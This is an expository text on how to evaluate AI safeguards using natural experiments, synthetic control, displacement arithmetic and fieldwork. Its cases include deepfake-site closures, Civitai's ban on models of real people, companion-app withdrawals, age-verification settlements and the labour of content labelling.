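The petition website Change.org created a natural experiment when it released an AI writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada ten weeks before releasing it in Australia. The tool, which drafts a petition from a short description, is not a safeguard, but a staggered release could be used to test one in the same way. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) compared the countries using 1.5 million petitions. Access to the tool made the median petition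 about 55 words longer, up from 110, and readers rated petitions written with access as better written and more persuasive. An evaluation of the text alone would have missed that the share of petitions reaching ten signatures fell by 4.65 percentage points relative to Australia, and that the share drawing a comment within a month did not clearly change.

Corpus and colleagues found that trends in Australia matched those in the other countries before the release, and again once everyone had the tool. This is good support for the parallel-trends assumption. The analysis is weaker because it leaves out 27 weeks of testing, when an unknown share of users in the three countries already had the tool and the trends could have diverged. Adding New Zealand and India as comparison countries gave similar results.

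### Building a comparison group

Sometimes no single group resembles the treated one closely enough. Synthetic control combines several untreated groups into a weighted average that followed the treated group's path before the intervention. If the weights are w₁, w₂ and so on, and the groups' outcomes are C₁, C₂ and so on, the counterfactual is

w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + w₃C₃ + …,

where no weight is negative and all of them add up to 1. A computer picks the weights that best reproduce the earlier path, and researchers then read any later gap between the treated group and the average as the effect.

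The average must closely match the treated group before the intervention, and the match must be one that would have continued without the intervention. The method fails if the intervention also changes the comparison groups, or if something else affects only the treated group at about the same time. A close match over many months makes an accidental resemblance less likely, but it doesn't rule out a later event that affects only the treated group.

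### The closure of MrDeepfakes

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, used synthetic control to study two events in 2025. On 28 April the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for sexual deepfakes, closed after losing a critical service provider. Because the events came so close together, the study treats them as one intervention.

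The researchers tracked three other sites for 48 weeks, from November 2024 to the end of September 2025. One was the anonymous forum 4chan, and the researchers left the other two unnamed to avoid sending them visitors. On each site, they compared sections likely to contain deepfakes with a weighted average of sections for other kinds of pornography.

| Site and section | Measure | Average weekly gap after 28 April | Rank in placebo test |
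|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | New contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | New contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |

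The last column comes from a placebo test. The researchers treated each comparison section in turn as the affected one, and ranked the sections by how sharply they departed from their own weighted averages. A section would rank first among 51 by chance about once in 51 times, but on 4chan, where only ten sections were available, the chance was one in ten. 4chan had also been offline from 14 to 25 April, and its boards may have recovered at different speeds.

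Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that activity stayed at or above the counterfactual on every site and that the two events displaced activity rather than suppressing it. One series, "Celebrities", fell below its counterfactual, but not significantly. The evidence against a large overall fall on these sites is strong, because five of the seven series rose more sharply than any of their comparisons, but the evidence that the two events caused the rise is weaker.

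On Website A, posts began to exceed the counterfactual in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. Users may have anticipated the law, but Britain's Online Safety Act also required sites to complete a risk assessment by 16 March. When the researchers moved the start of the intervention to that date, the average gap was 763 posts a week, almost unchanged. This check shows that the increase was real and lasting, but it doesn't identify the cause.

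Better image generators could explain much of the pattern. Better tools would increase posts in the deepfake sections but not in the ordinary pornography sections, so no weighted average of the ordinary sections could reproduce the increase. On Website B, the "AI-generated" label can cover pictures of people who do not exist. Use of the "Fakes" label, which is for images altered to look like somebody else, did not change significantly, but users choose their own labels and may have avoided that one.

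The size of the increase also suggests that migration explains only part of it. Earlier research cited in the study counted 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes over about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. The site was probably busier by the end, but Website A alone gained more than five times that many posts a week. These new posts are very unlikely to have all come from people who would otherwise have kept posting on MrDeepfakes at their old pace. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also describe net growth beyond displacement.

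None of this tests a technical safeguard, because the new law and the loss of a service provider left every image generator as capable as before. A filter inside a generator, by contrast, could stop people who lack the skill to run another one. The study also measured the threat of enforcement more than enforcement itself, since the researchers found no evidence that the three sites were taking images down. It does show why activity on a closed site is a poor measure of the closure's effect. MrDeepfakes itself had opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum.

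### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai's ban came closer to a technical safeguard because it removed tools for making deepfakes. Civitai is a website where people share image-generation models. Most are adapters, small add-ons that teach a general model to draw something specific, such as one woman's face. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) identified almost 35,000 models for making pictures of real people, mainly on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and some depicted Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Of 2,000 examined closely, 96 per cent depicted women. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) found that models for making pictures of real people made up about 15 per cent of all adapters on Civitai.

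In May 2025, under pressure from new laws and payment companies, Civitai banned AI models of real people. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes what followed, based on reports by the news site 404 Media. Users organised to save more than 5,000 of the banned models and reuploaded them to Hugging Face, a general library of AI models. Hugging Face prohibits sexual content made without consent, but some of the models stayed there for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them.

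On this count, about one in seven of the banned models (5,000 of almost 35,000) reappeared on Hugging Face. The true rate of displacement could be much higher. People who had already downloaded a model still had it, other sites kept copies, and the users who organised the re-uploading presumably saved the most popular models first. Hawkins and colleagues also found that making a new adapter took as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. Nobody has figures for how many pictures people made with these models before and after the ban.

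*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) tracked all kinds of harmful image models across eight sites. On 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its content rules, a very large batch of models originally from Civitai appeared on CivArchive, an archive with no published content policy. The number of new harmful models on Civitai barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

These figures are poor evidence about deepfakes, because only about 4 per cent of the models in the study were for depicting real people. Two monthly counts are also too few to establish a trend, and they probably leave out models that Civitai had deleted before the researchers collected their data. CivArchive lists models copied from elsewhere, so the sudden batch shows that the models stayed available, but it doesn't show that their makers or users had moved.

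### Does partial displacement defeat a safeguard?

Kamachee and colleagues argue that a safeguard on one product can reduce harm by adding friction, or extra effort, even if determined people can go elsewhere. They reject the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument that such a safeguard is pointless. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, they argue, and some will give up if they have to find an obscure website or train an adapter themselves.

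How much it helps depends on what the people who move go on to do. If a safeguard blocks B harmful acts, a share d of them reappears elsewhere, and each of those does s times as much harm as the original would have done, the net reduction, measured in original acts, is

B × (1 − d × s).

Suppose that a filter blocks 1,000 pictures and 40 per cent reappear on another site. If the new pictures are equally harmful, the filter still prevents as much harm as 600 pictures would have caused. If they are twice as harmful, perhaps because they are more explicit, the benefit shrinks to 200, and if they are three times as harmful, the filter makes matters worse. If only one picture in seven reappeared, each would have to be seven times as harmful to wipe out the benefit. Evidence that displacement occurs therefore doesn't show that a safeguard has failed, because that depends on how common and how harmful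 the displacement is.

Online piracy provides some evidence that friction can change behaviour. Kamachee and colleagues cite research in which removing pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent, although people who kept looking could still find them. The parallel is imperfect because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, whereas someone who wants a sexual picture of a classmate has no legitimate alternative. That person might give up, or might search harder than a pirate would.

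Their other main example is Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators that anyone can download. Stability AI trained the first version on lightly filtered web data. It removed adult images from the training data for version 2, but appears to have abandoned that policy with the later SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for explicit images and for adapted models labelled as explicit.

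| Version | Search results for explicit images | Explicit models | Explicit models per non-explicit one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | more than 179,000 | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 (filtered) | 128 | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | more than 300,000 | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The difference is large, but some of it must reflect displacement. Version 1 remained free to download, so people who wanted explicit pictures could keep using it. Users also complained that version 2 was bad at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles. The last column partly adjusts for version 2's general unpopularity and shows a much smaller difference. The filter clearly made version 2 less useful for pornography, but to find out whether it reduced the total number of explicit images, researchers would have to count those from all versions together, before and after version 2's release. If Stability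 AI had also filtered version 1, people would have had fewer alternatives, which is a reason to expect safeguards to work better when developers adopt them early and together.

### When a restriction hurts users

Restrictions can block people who aren't trying to hurt anybody. In late 2025, under legal pressure over the suicide of a 14-year-old user, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s chat freely with its characters, and some who lost access were very distressed. Users had also protested when Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examines 30 events in which a company altered or withdrew an AI companion. Half had a safety or regulatory reason, and most of the others were commercial decisions or ordinary product changes.

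For 19 of the events, the researchers collected about 7.1 million posts and comments from Reddit communities about the products, covering the 90 days before each change and the 14 days after it. Software trained on earlier Reddit posts estimated how many of them expressed anxiety, stress, loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts. The researchers then ran an interrupted time series analysis, using communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa as controls so that widespread distress over a news story would not be counted as an effect of losing a companion.

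When a change took effect, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10 per cent and the odds of stress by about 6 per cent. The odds of suicidal expression rose by 11.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from a fall of 1 per cent to a rise of 25 per cent. If 2 per cent of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts beforehand, an 11.5 per cent rise in the odds would bring the share to about 2.2 per cent. The increase in stress faded slowly over the following days.

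The effect depended on the kind of change. Do and colleagues compared changes that removed something the relationship depended on, such as a particular model or the freedom to role-play, with changes that left it intact. The rise in the odds of suicidal expression was 46 per cent greater after changes of the first kind, with an interval of 10 to 91 per cent. Loneliness rose more when companies did not offer users practical help, such as a way to export their conversations or keep using the old model for a while. A provider that has to withdraw a companion for safety reasons could offer that help without much weakening the restriction.

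These estimates do not isolate the effect of safety restrictions, because the analysis pools the restrictions with bankruptcies and routine updates. The selection of events probably exaggerates the average, since the researchers generally included a change only if users had reacted badly or had lost the companion. Distressed people may also post more after a change while contented people stay quiet, which would raise the share of anxious posts even if nobody felt worse. The study tracks language on Reddit for two weeks and does not measure illness or injury. It can't show whether a restriction protected other users, or whether those who grieved at first were better off six months later.

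Displacement complicates this case too. Do and colleagues describe a survey of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. Users often spoke of the loss as a death and tried to recreate their companion on another platform. A teenager who loses a restricted chatbot may likewise turn to one with fewer safeguards, and the first company would see only that the teenager had left. Because Character.AI's ban applied only to users under 18, researchers could compare people just below that age with people just above it, before and after the ban. They would need to ask both groups about their mood, sleep and friends, and which other chatbots they had started using.

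## Effects on power and institutions, and what follows from ignoring them

To enforce a ban on users under 18, like Character.AI's, a company has to decide which of its users are adults. This gives the company authority over everyone who uses the product, including the adults the ban was never meant to affect. Surveys about mood, sleep and friends would miss this change because it is a change in what people are allowed to do and who decides that.

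### Systems of power and affordances

Systems of power are the structures and institutions that distribute authority, resources and recognition in a society. They include governments, companies and courts, as well as social norms, such as ideas about whose looks are attractive. An affordance is an action that a technology enables, encourages or constrains in a particular setting. For instance, a search engine that autocompletes questions makes some questions easier to ask than others.

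Davies and colleagues use Safiya Noble's study of Google Search to connect the two ideas. The engine suggested stereotypes about Black women that reflected a prejudice much older than the internet, and picking one took less effort than typing something else. People's choices then directed traffic towards material that repeated the stereotype, which helped to shape what others found online and gave the prejudice a new way to spread.

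If Google had blocked the worst suggestions, a test of suggestions would have recorded an improvement. But one company would still have decided what people saw when they searched for "black girls", and the girls would have had no say in it. Noble documented what the engine displayed. How far it changed anyone's beliefs is a separate causal question that is harder to answer.

### The argument and its premises

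Davies and colleagues argue that AI researchers are well placed to design changes to a model, but need social scientists to understand systems of power and to anticipate a model's effects on society. They write mainly about models. Applied to safeguards, their reasoning has three premises:

1. Models enter institutions that already distribute power.
2. A safeguard changes who may do what, who defines harm and who bears the cost.
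3. Tests of outputs do not record those changes.

A safeguard can therefore pass its tests and leave social harm unchanged, or make it worse. This possibility doesn't imply that most safeguards fail this way, and it depends on which tests a developer runs. For example, a test that measures wrongful refusals by dialect does capture one way a safeguard shifts burdens onto a weaker group.

Beauty filters are a clearer example of what output tests miss. Davies and colleagues discuss photo editors that make people look thinner or lighter-skinned. A classifier that looks for nudity, hatred or violence would pass all of these pictures because nothing in them is offensive. Any harm the filters do comes from spreading a standard of beauty that users then judge themselves by and, in some societies, from reinforcing a racial hierarchy.

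Research has linked older filters to body-image disorders in teenagers, though this does not establish that the filters cause the disorders. At a trial in February 2026, a plaintiff's lawyer said that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had consulted 18 outside experts about its filters and that all of them raised concerns (Education Week, 2026). Such concerns cannot replace measuring the filters' effects, but no test of the pictures would have prompted them.

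### A remedy that cost revenue

Safeguards also depend on existing institutions, since someone inside a company has to approve them. The best-known example is the internal research at Facebook and Instagram that Davies and colleagues cite. Documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed in 2021 describe one remedy. In late 2019 the company tested hiding like counts on other people's posts, hoping to make teenagers less anxious about their own. Teenagers in the tests reported good effects on themselves and others. Instagram's revenue fell by about 1 per cent, with a margin of error nearly as large.

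Facebook dropped its plan to hide likes. Older users, who made up about 95 per cent of its audience, worried little about likes, so a benefit to teenagers barely affected the overall result. Instagram released the feature in May 2021, 14 months later than planned, and only as an option users had to switch on. Revenue was one consideration, but hiding likes also made popular posts harder to find, and the company's own researchers thought their results made a weak case for the launch.

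Testimony in 2026 gives more direct evidence of the commercial motive. George Volichenko, who worked on Instagram's well-being team until 2023, told a federal court that the team had wanted to turn on break reminders by default for younger teenagers. The team did not get approval. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he said, referring to measures of how long and how often people use Meta's products (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*). Very few teenagers used the optional reminders. Instagram made them the default for teenagers in 2024.

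While the reminder was optional, Instagram could truthfully list it among its safeguards even though it reached hardly anyone. It would have passed a technical test, since it presumably appeared whenever a user had asked for it. Parents who worried less because they had heard of the feature would have been falsely reassured. Even after the default changed, the benefits may be modest. The Next Web's *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram’s Take a Break feature helped less* reports that Instagram's chief conceded the feature had done less good than the company hoped.

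Other claims about Meta come from people who are suing it. *Meta's Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm* (The Tech Oversight Project, 2025), a campaign group's summary of court documents, reports that Instagram's growth team expected to lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year if it made accounts private by default. Plaintiffs also allege that Meta blocked tests of safety features that it feared would slow its growth, according to RNZ (2025). If that is true, the company's commercial interests affected which safeguards it evaluated as well as which it released. According to The Jerusalem Post, Meta denies trying to addict children and says its research found no clear link between teenagers' use of social media and poor well-being.

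In August 2026 Meta agreed to hide like counts from users under 18 by default, nearly seven years after it tested the idea. Meta (2026) announced this as part of a proposed settlement with attorneys general from most US states, which still needed a court's approval. In the Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026), Katharina Kopp objects that the settlement leaves Meta's business model unchanged. She says that Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, and that designs that hold young people's attention serve that business. If she is right, Meta will have the same financial reason to resist the next remedy.

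### Age checks and the people they affect

Some safeguards sort people into groups and allow each group to do different things. xAI did this when it limited Grok's image generation to paying users, and age checks do it on a far larger scale. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), California's chatbot law, signed on 10 September 2026, requires companies either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors.

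New York's chatbot law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and bans 12 kinds of chatbot feature for minors, including encouraging self-harm and pretending to be human. Companies can either remove these features for everyone in the state or confirm that users who want them are adults (Popular AI, 2026, *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*). They must offer several ways to prove age, including at least one that doesn't require government identification, and delete the age data afterwards (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

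Governor Kathy Hochul defended the New York law by saying no company should sell children chatbots "pretending to be their friend or more", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*. Supporters of age checks also have the practical argument that a protection for minors is of little use if a child can avoid it by claiming to be 30, or if a self-declared 13-year-old can stay on an adult account, as in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests of ChatGPT.

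Critics object that an age check meant for children applies to everyone. In ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a think-tank report, Alex Ambrose notes that some adults have no government identification and that others would have to give up their anonymity. OpenAI estimates age from signals such as an account's age and when its owner is active. Adults it mistakes for minors have to submit a selfie for a face scan to regain full access. Ambrose considers such estimates less intrusive than identity documents. She cites one supplier's success rate of 99.3 per cent for users aged 13 to 17, but that figure does not measure how many adults the software mistakes for teenagers.

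The proposed Meta settlement has the same gap. It would require Meta to assess the age of every Facebook and Instagram user in the participating states. Within two years, Meta's methods would have to mistake no more than 5 per cent of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10 per cent of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults. The digital rights group EFF (2026) points out that the settlement doesn't limit how many adults can be mistaken for teenagers. Those adults could appeal, but until they succeeded they would face a two-hour daily limit and a block on most features from midnight to 6 a.m.

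An invented example shows why the missing limit on wrongly restricted adults matters. A service has 90 million adult users and 10 million teenage users, and its age check misclassifies 5 per cent of each group, so it restricts 4.5 million adults and lets 500,000 teenagers through. The company then makes the check stricter, so that it misses 3 per cent of teenagers but misclassifies 8 per cent of adults. The change protects another 200,000 teenagers and restricts another 2.7 million adults, or 13 to 14 adults for each teenager. A regulator who looked only at the capped error rate, the share of teenagers missed, would see the improvement but not the additional restrictions on adults.

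Some teenagers may also be worse off. Under the settlement, they can get the restrictions loosened only by linking their account to a parent's. The parent then learns who their contacts are and who messages them, and gets a notice if they repeatedly search for suicide or self-harm. Many parents will use this information to help. But Ambrose, writing about similar proposals for chatbots, warns that monitoring can endanger children whose parents do not have their interests at heart. Ambrose also notes that some young people ask chatbots questions about sexuality or health that they feel unsafe asking at home.

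The settlement also affects who defines harm. Meta's rules on restricted goods and nudity help determine what teenagers may see. EFF says Meta has used its restricted goods rules to remove information about abortion medication and has applied its nudity rules inconsistently, including to posts about breast cancer. Attorneys general will be able to enforce the settlement's content terms, and EFF fears they will press Meta to hide more material about sexual health. Counting how much "inappropriate" content reaches teenagers could not test this prediction, because the count would rely on the disputed definition.

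Less intrusive designs exist. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, passed in 2025, asks parents to enter a child's age when they set up a device, which then passes an age bracket to apps. Nobody has to show photo identification, according to The Record's *California enacts age verification, chatbot laws*. Ambrose proposes a similar design, an optional "child flag" on a device. Neither design makes adults prove their age, but both rely on parents to act, so they may do least for children whose parents pay little attention. They also move work from app makers to operating system makers, which may be one reason Meta campaigns for age checks in app stores.

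The best design will depend partly on how well each works, and the New York law has not yet come into force. Critics may be overestimating how many adults will be shut out, and supporters how many children will be safer. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) announces an independent auditor for the settlement. Measuring both kinds of error would be a sensible first task, especially as Geist (2026) expects that the settlement's approach to age could become the standard elsewhere.

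### The workers who label harmful material

To train a classifier that recognises descriptions of child abuse, a developer needs examples that somebody has read and labelled. In January 2023, TIME magazine reported that OpenAI had paid a contractor, Sama, for such work. Sama's employees in Kenya labelled passages about sexual abuse, murder and self-harm, and took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Some described lasting distress. Sama ended the contract early, in February 2022.

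A classifier trained on 100,000 labelled passages may block millions of harmful ones, which can greatly reduce how often people read such material. But a small group of workers has to read the training passages, and each of them sees far more harmful material than almost any user would have. An evaluation that surveys only users will measure the benefit and miss the harm to these workers. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) summarises a talk by Marie-Therese Png, who argued that a few companies can rely on cheap labour from poorer countries because power is concentrated in those companies.

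The Kenyan case is about five years old and comes from journalists' interviews, which can't show how the workers would have fared in other jobs. AI models have also taken over some of the rating. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model ranks answers according to a written list of principles, which should reduce the need for people to read the worst ones. To find out how much exposure remains, investigators could ask providers and their contractors how many hours people spend on such material, what they are paid, and how their health was before and after the work.

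### Who writes the rules

Someone still has to write the principles, and Anthropic's staff wrote the early ones. Valenzuela and Harding describe an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose rules and vote on one another's proposals. The researchers kept the rules with enough agreement, then trained one model on the public's list and another on the company's. The two lists differed noticeably. The models performed equally well, and the one trained on the public's list showed slightly less bias on the BBQ benchmark. BBQ has weaknesses that limit what can be concluded from that result.

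Google DeepMind researchers instead held focus groups with women, African Americans, Southeast Asian Americans and Latino Americans. The resulting rules also differed from developers' rules, and participants said the process made them feel empowered. Yet in both projects a company chose the method and could ignore the result. Participants could not appeal against the final rules or dismiss the people who wrote them. Requiring broad agreement can also exclude a rule that matters greatly to 5 per cent of people and not at all to the rest.

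A mathematical result by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell suggests that leaving a group out can harm it as well as deny it a benefit. They considered someone who wants several things but optimises a measure that includes only some of them. Under certain assumptions, continued optimisation eventually makes that person worse off, because it takes resources from whatever the measure omits. Hadfield-Menell applies the same reasoning to groups of people. If a company has a fixed number of reviewer hours and its safety score covers only English, every hour it moves from Swahili to English can improve the score. Swahili speakers may end up with no reviewers.

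The result assumes that the things people want are independent, which is often untrue. A better English filter might also help Swahili speakers if the model transfers what it learns. But the example shows how a developer could unintentionally harm a group by improving a score that leaves the group out.

### The race to the bottom

When a provider leaves a fault in a model, every deployer has to decide whether to pay for a repair. This is wasteful. If the provider could fix the fault once for $5 million, and 200 deployers would each spend $100,000 on a filter, leaving the repair to the deployers would cost $20 million. Davies and colleagues are more concerned that many deployers will not pay at all, even if they would prefer a market in which everyone did.

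Suppose two companies each earn $10 million from deploying a product without safeguards. Adding a safeguard costs a company $3 million but increases public trust in such products, which is worth $2 million to each of the two companies.

| | B installs a safeguard | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A installs a safeguard | A earns 11, B earns 11 | A earns 9, B earns 12 |
| A does not | A earns 12, B earns 9 | A earns 10, B earns 10 |

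A earns 1 more by leaving the safeguard out, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore leave it out and earn 10 each, when they could have earned 11 each by including it. Social scientists call this a collective action problem. Davies and colleagues add that employees who object may be unable to change the outcome because they fear losing their income or their right to stay in the country.

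The problem disappears if a safeguard brings its owner an extra private benefit of more than 1, such as customers who choose the safer product. Davies and colleagues hope that responsible companies will gain this way. They cite research in which companies with strong social responsibility records had better returns during the 2008–2009 financial crisis, and an estimate that prosecutors impose 65 per cent lower sanctions on such companies. Neither finding concerns AI, and prosecutors may simply be more lenient towards companies with good reputations. Volichenko's testimony suggests that managers at Instagram expected a safeguard to cost more than it would bring in.

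Rules that bind every competitor are another solution. Meta argues that its new limits will work only if rivals adopt them, because teenagers who meet a restriction on one app "simply move to another". The settlement includes an incentive for this. If TikTok and YouTube join, the daily limit for teenagers falls from two hours to one and the night-time block grows from six hours to nine. The privacy group EPIC notes that about 30 per cent of the money depends on the two companies adopting matching restrictions and making their own payments.

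Meta has an obvious interest in imposing its own costs on competitors, and its announcement gave no figures on how many teenagers move to other platforms. But children's advocates also want the protections on every platform, according to Newsday. Davies and colleagues would put the obligation on the provider instead, as a duty of care to anticipate harms, tell deployers about them and act to reduce them. That would work well for faults in training data, which deployers cannot correct, but less well for a hospital's or school's particular use of a model, which the provider may know nothing about.

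### Four objections

An investigator can study effects on power by asking about particular changes, many of which are easy to count. There are good reasons to distrust any single score for power. Some critics will say that power is too vague to measure. Ambrose makes a similar complaint about laws that impose a duty of care against "harm". She expects companies that can't tell what such a law forbids to block helpful material about mental health or sexuality to avoid lawsuits. Participants at the Stanford workshop worried that researchers who rush to turn a rich social concept into a formula end up measuring a thin version of it.

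| What a safeguard may change | What investigators could count |
|---|---|
| Access | Adults whom an age check treats as minors |
| Ability to object | Appeals that succeed, and how long they take |
| Burden | Hours that workers spend reading abusive material |
| Control | Safeguards that managers rejected, and their reasons |

The last row requires evidence from inside a company, which interviews and fieldwork can sometimes provide. Once that is done, the objection rules out only summarizing the results in a single number.

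The critics are right that the fair distribution of power is a political question. No measurement can establish whether protecting one more teenager justifies restricting 13 adults, and elected representatives disagree about such matters too. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US House of Representatives passed a package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117, but left out the duty of care that senators consider essential. Still, a company that sets the threshold of an age check is making this political choice, usually in private. Publishing both error rates would let other people dispute it. The critics' objection therefore limits what evaluators may conclude from their figures, but it is not a reason to stop collecting them.

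Providers did not invent racism, and they can't cure the loneliness that leads someone to a companion app, but they do choose which data to use and what a product encourages. They sometimes reply that they are not responsible for society. Davies and colleagues discuss one version of this objection, that data from the web merely reflects what people have written, so a provider has no duty to correct it. This objection holds only for what providers don't control. American states relied on a similar distinction when they sued Meta over its own product design instead of its users' posts (Fortune, 2026). In a separate case in Los Angeles, Meta and Google were held liable for harm to a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child, and she was awarded $6 million. These cases concern social media, and experts still dispute how much harm its design causes, but they support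 the principle that companies are responsible for the choices they control.

Broad assessment may delay urgent fixes. Davies and colleagues concede that research across disciplines can be slow and expensive, and that competing priorities can blur its focus. Participants at the Stanford workshop also asked how to keep long consultation from delaying justice. This objection holds in emergencies, such as when a model gives out suicide instructions. The provider can then block the output first and study the side effects afterwards, when it can still adjust or remove the block.

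It is much weaker for safeguards that are slow to install and hard to undo. Meta will have a year to introduce its age checks, and most of the settlement's terms will last ten years. A pilot during that first year could estimate how many adults the checks would wrongly restrict, and how quickly appeals would restore their access, before the system covers everyone.

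## Interviews, fieldwork and tracing causes inside institutions

Investigators who pilot an age check can count the adults who appeal a wrongful restriction and measure how long they wait for an answer, but these figures don't explain why other wrongly restricted adults never appealed. Some may not have wanted the blocked features, while others may have given up on the form or refused to have their faces scanned. To tell these groups apart, investigators have to ask people, watch them or read the records they leave.

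### Five ways to gather evidence

| Method | What investigators do | Claim it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnography | Spend weeks or months watching people at work or at home | What people actually do with a safeguard | It covers few places, and people may act differently when watched |
| Interviews | Ask people about their experience | How people understood a safeguard and why they reacted as they did | People forget, and they like to appear sensible |
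| Document analysis | Read emails, minutes, contracts and logs | What an organisation knew and decided, and when | Authors write for an audience, and damaging records may be missing |
| Participatory evaluation | Let affected people help choose the questions and collect evidence | Which harms matter to them, including ones that experts missed | Those with time to join may not represent the rest |
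| Repeated surveys | Put the same questions to the same people at intervals | How experiences change, and for whom | People drop out, and a change may have other causes |

Observation can catch behaviour that nobody would think to ask about. Pawson and Tilley (2004), in *Realist Evaluation*, recount a study of city-centre security cameras in which researchers saw young people stage mock fights to waste police time. Documents often don't show why people wrote what they did. *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (2026) found explicit restrictions on the AI's behaviour in only 29.8 per cent of the instructions that schoolteachers wrote for classroom chatbots. Interviews could have shown whether the teachers trusted the system's built-in limits or had not thought about limits at all.

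Participatory evaluation has a long history outside AI. In *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, Oduro and Kneese point to American housing audits in which researchers and community organisations exposed discrimination against Black home-buyers. They also describe researchers at the University of Washington who recorded their own use of generative AI for several months and noticed subtle prejudice against disabled people in some results. Such work can reveal harms that nobody had listed, but it can't show how common they are.

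The choice of participants also affects what counts as success. In *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025), researchers designed an AI tool with staff of social service agencies and then studied how well it worked for those staff, but the agencies' clients might have judged it differently.

### Safeguards in daily use

Human oversight is a safeguard in which people check an AI system's work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on it is theoretical or uses artificial checking tasks in controlled studies. Recent field studies give some idea of what happens outside controlled studies.

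Studies repeatedly find a gap between the safeguards people recommend and those they use. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) questioned staff who defend organisations against cyberattacks. Nearly all suggested having the AI look up reliable documents before answering, but only one reported doing this. Some recommended keeping AI on their own servers to prevent data leaks, yet relied on commercial cloud services.

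Checking also varies where everyone accepts responsibility for it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 social workers in 17 local authorities about AI tools that transcribe their conversations. According to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*, the social workers took full responsibility for the tools but differed widely on how much oversight the tools needed. The authorities' evaluations focused on efficiency rather than on people receiving care. Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026) reports that the institute saw a "great risk" of inaccurate information entering care records. The interviews are good evidence that practice is inconsistent, but estimating an error rate would require comparing the records with the original conversations.

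Workers sometimes provide a safeguard that an outsider would credit to the model. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026) reports that staff of small Kenyan and Nigerian businesses said they verified AI drafts before sending them to clients, worked out where information had come from and kept some tasks away from AI. They also repaired or abandoned drafts that fitted local circumstances too badly. A test of the messages that clients received would miss this work, and would overestimate how safe the model is in a business where nobody has time to check.

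Interviews have helped to explain the results of a trial in schools. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that British pupils helped by an AI tutor under human supervision answered 66.2 per cent of first questions in the next unit correctly, compared with 60.7 per cent for pupils helped by human tutors alone. The confidence intervals overlap. The researchers interviewed five of the supervising tutors, and all five described a similar difficulty with the way the AI taught through questions. One said that pupils "just got frustrated" and lost interest, so the tutor overrode the AI. Someone who only counted overrides might have assumed that the tutors were correcting unsafe answers.

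Frustration could also weaken a safeguard by driving people away. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026), 132 programming students each tried one of four AI assistants, assigned at random. The lowest ratings went to the assistant that taught by asking questions and had full information about the students' work. The researchers worry that students who find an approved assistant too restrictive will switch to a general chatbot. Ratings can't show whether students switched, but a survey repeated through the term could.

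### Four tests of a causal explanation

Process tracing is a way to find out whether one event caused another in a particular case. Investigators set out rival explanations, work out what traces each would have left, and look for those traces. The method can help where randomising is hard, as it is with a country's policy and many changes inside an institution. *Straws-in-the-wind, Hoops and Smoking Guns*, by Punton and Welle, discusses its use in evaluating Oxfam's work on health care in Ghana and a hunger index's influence on policy in Tanzania.

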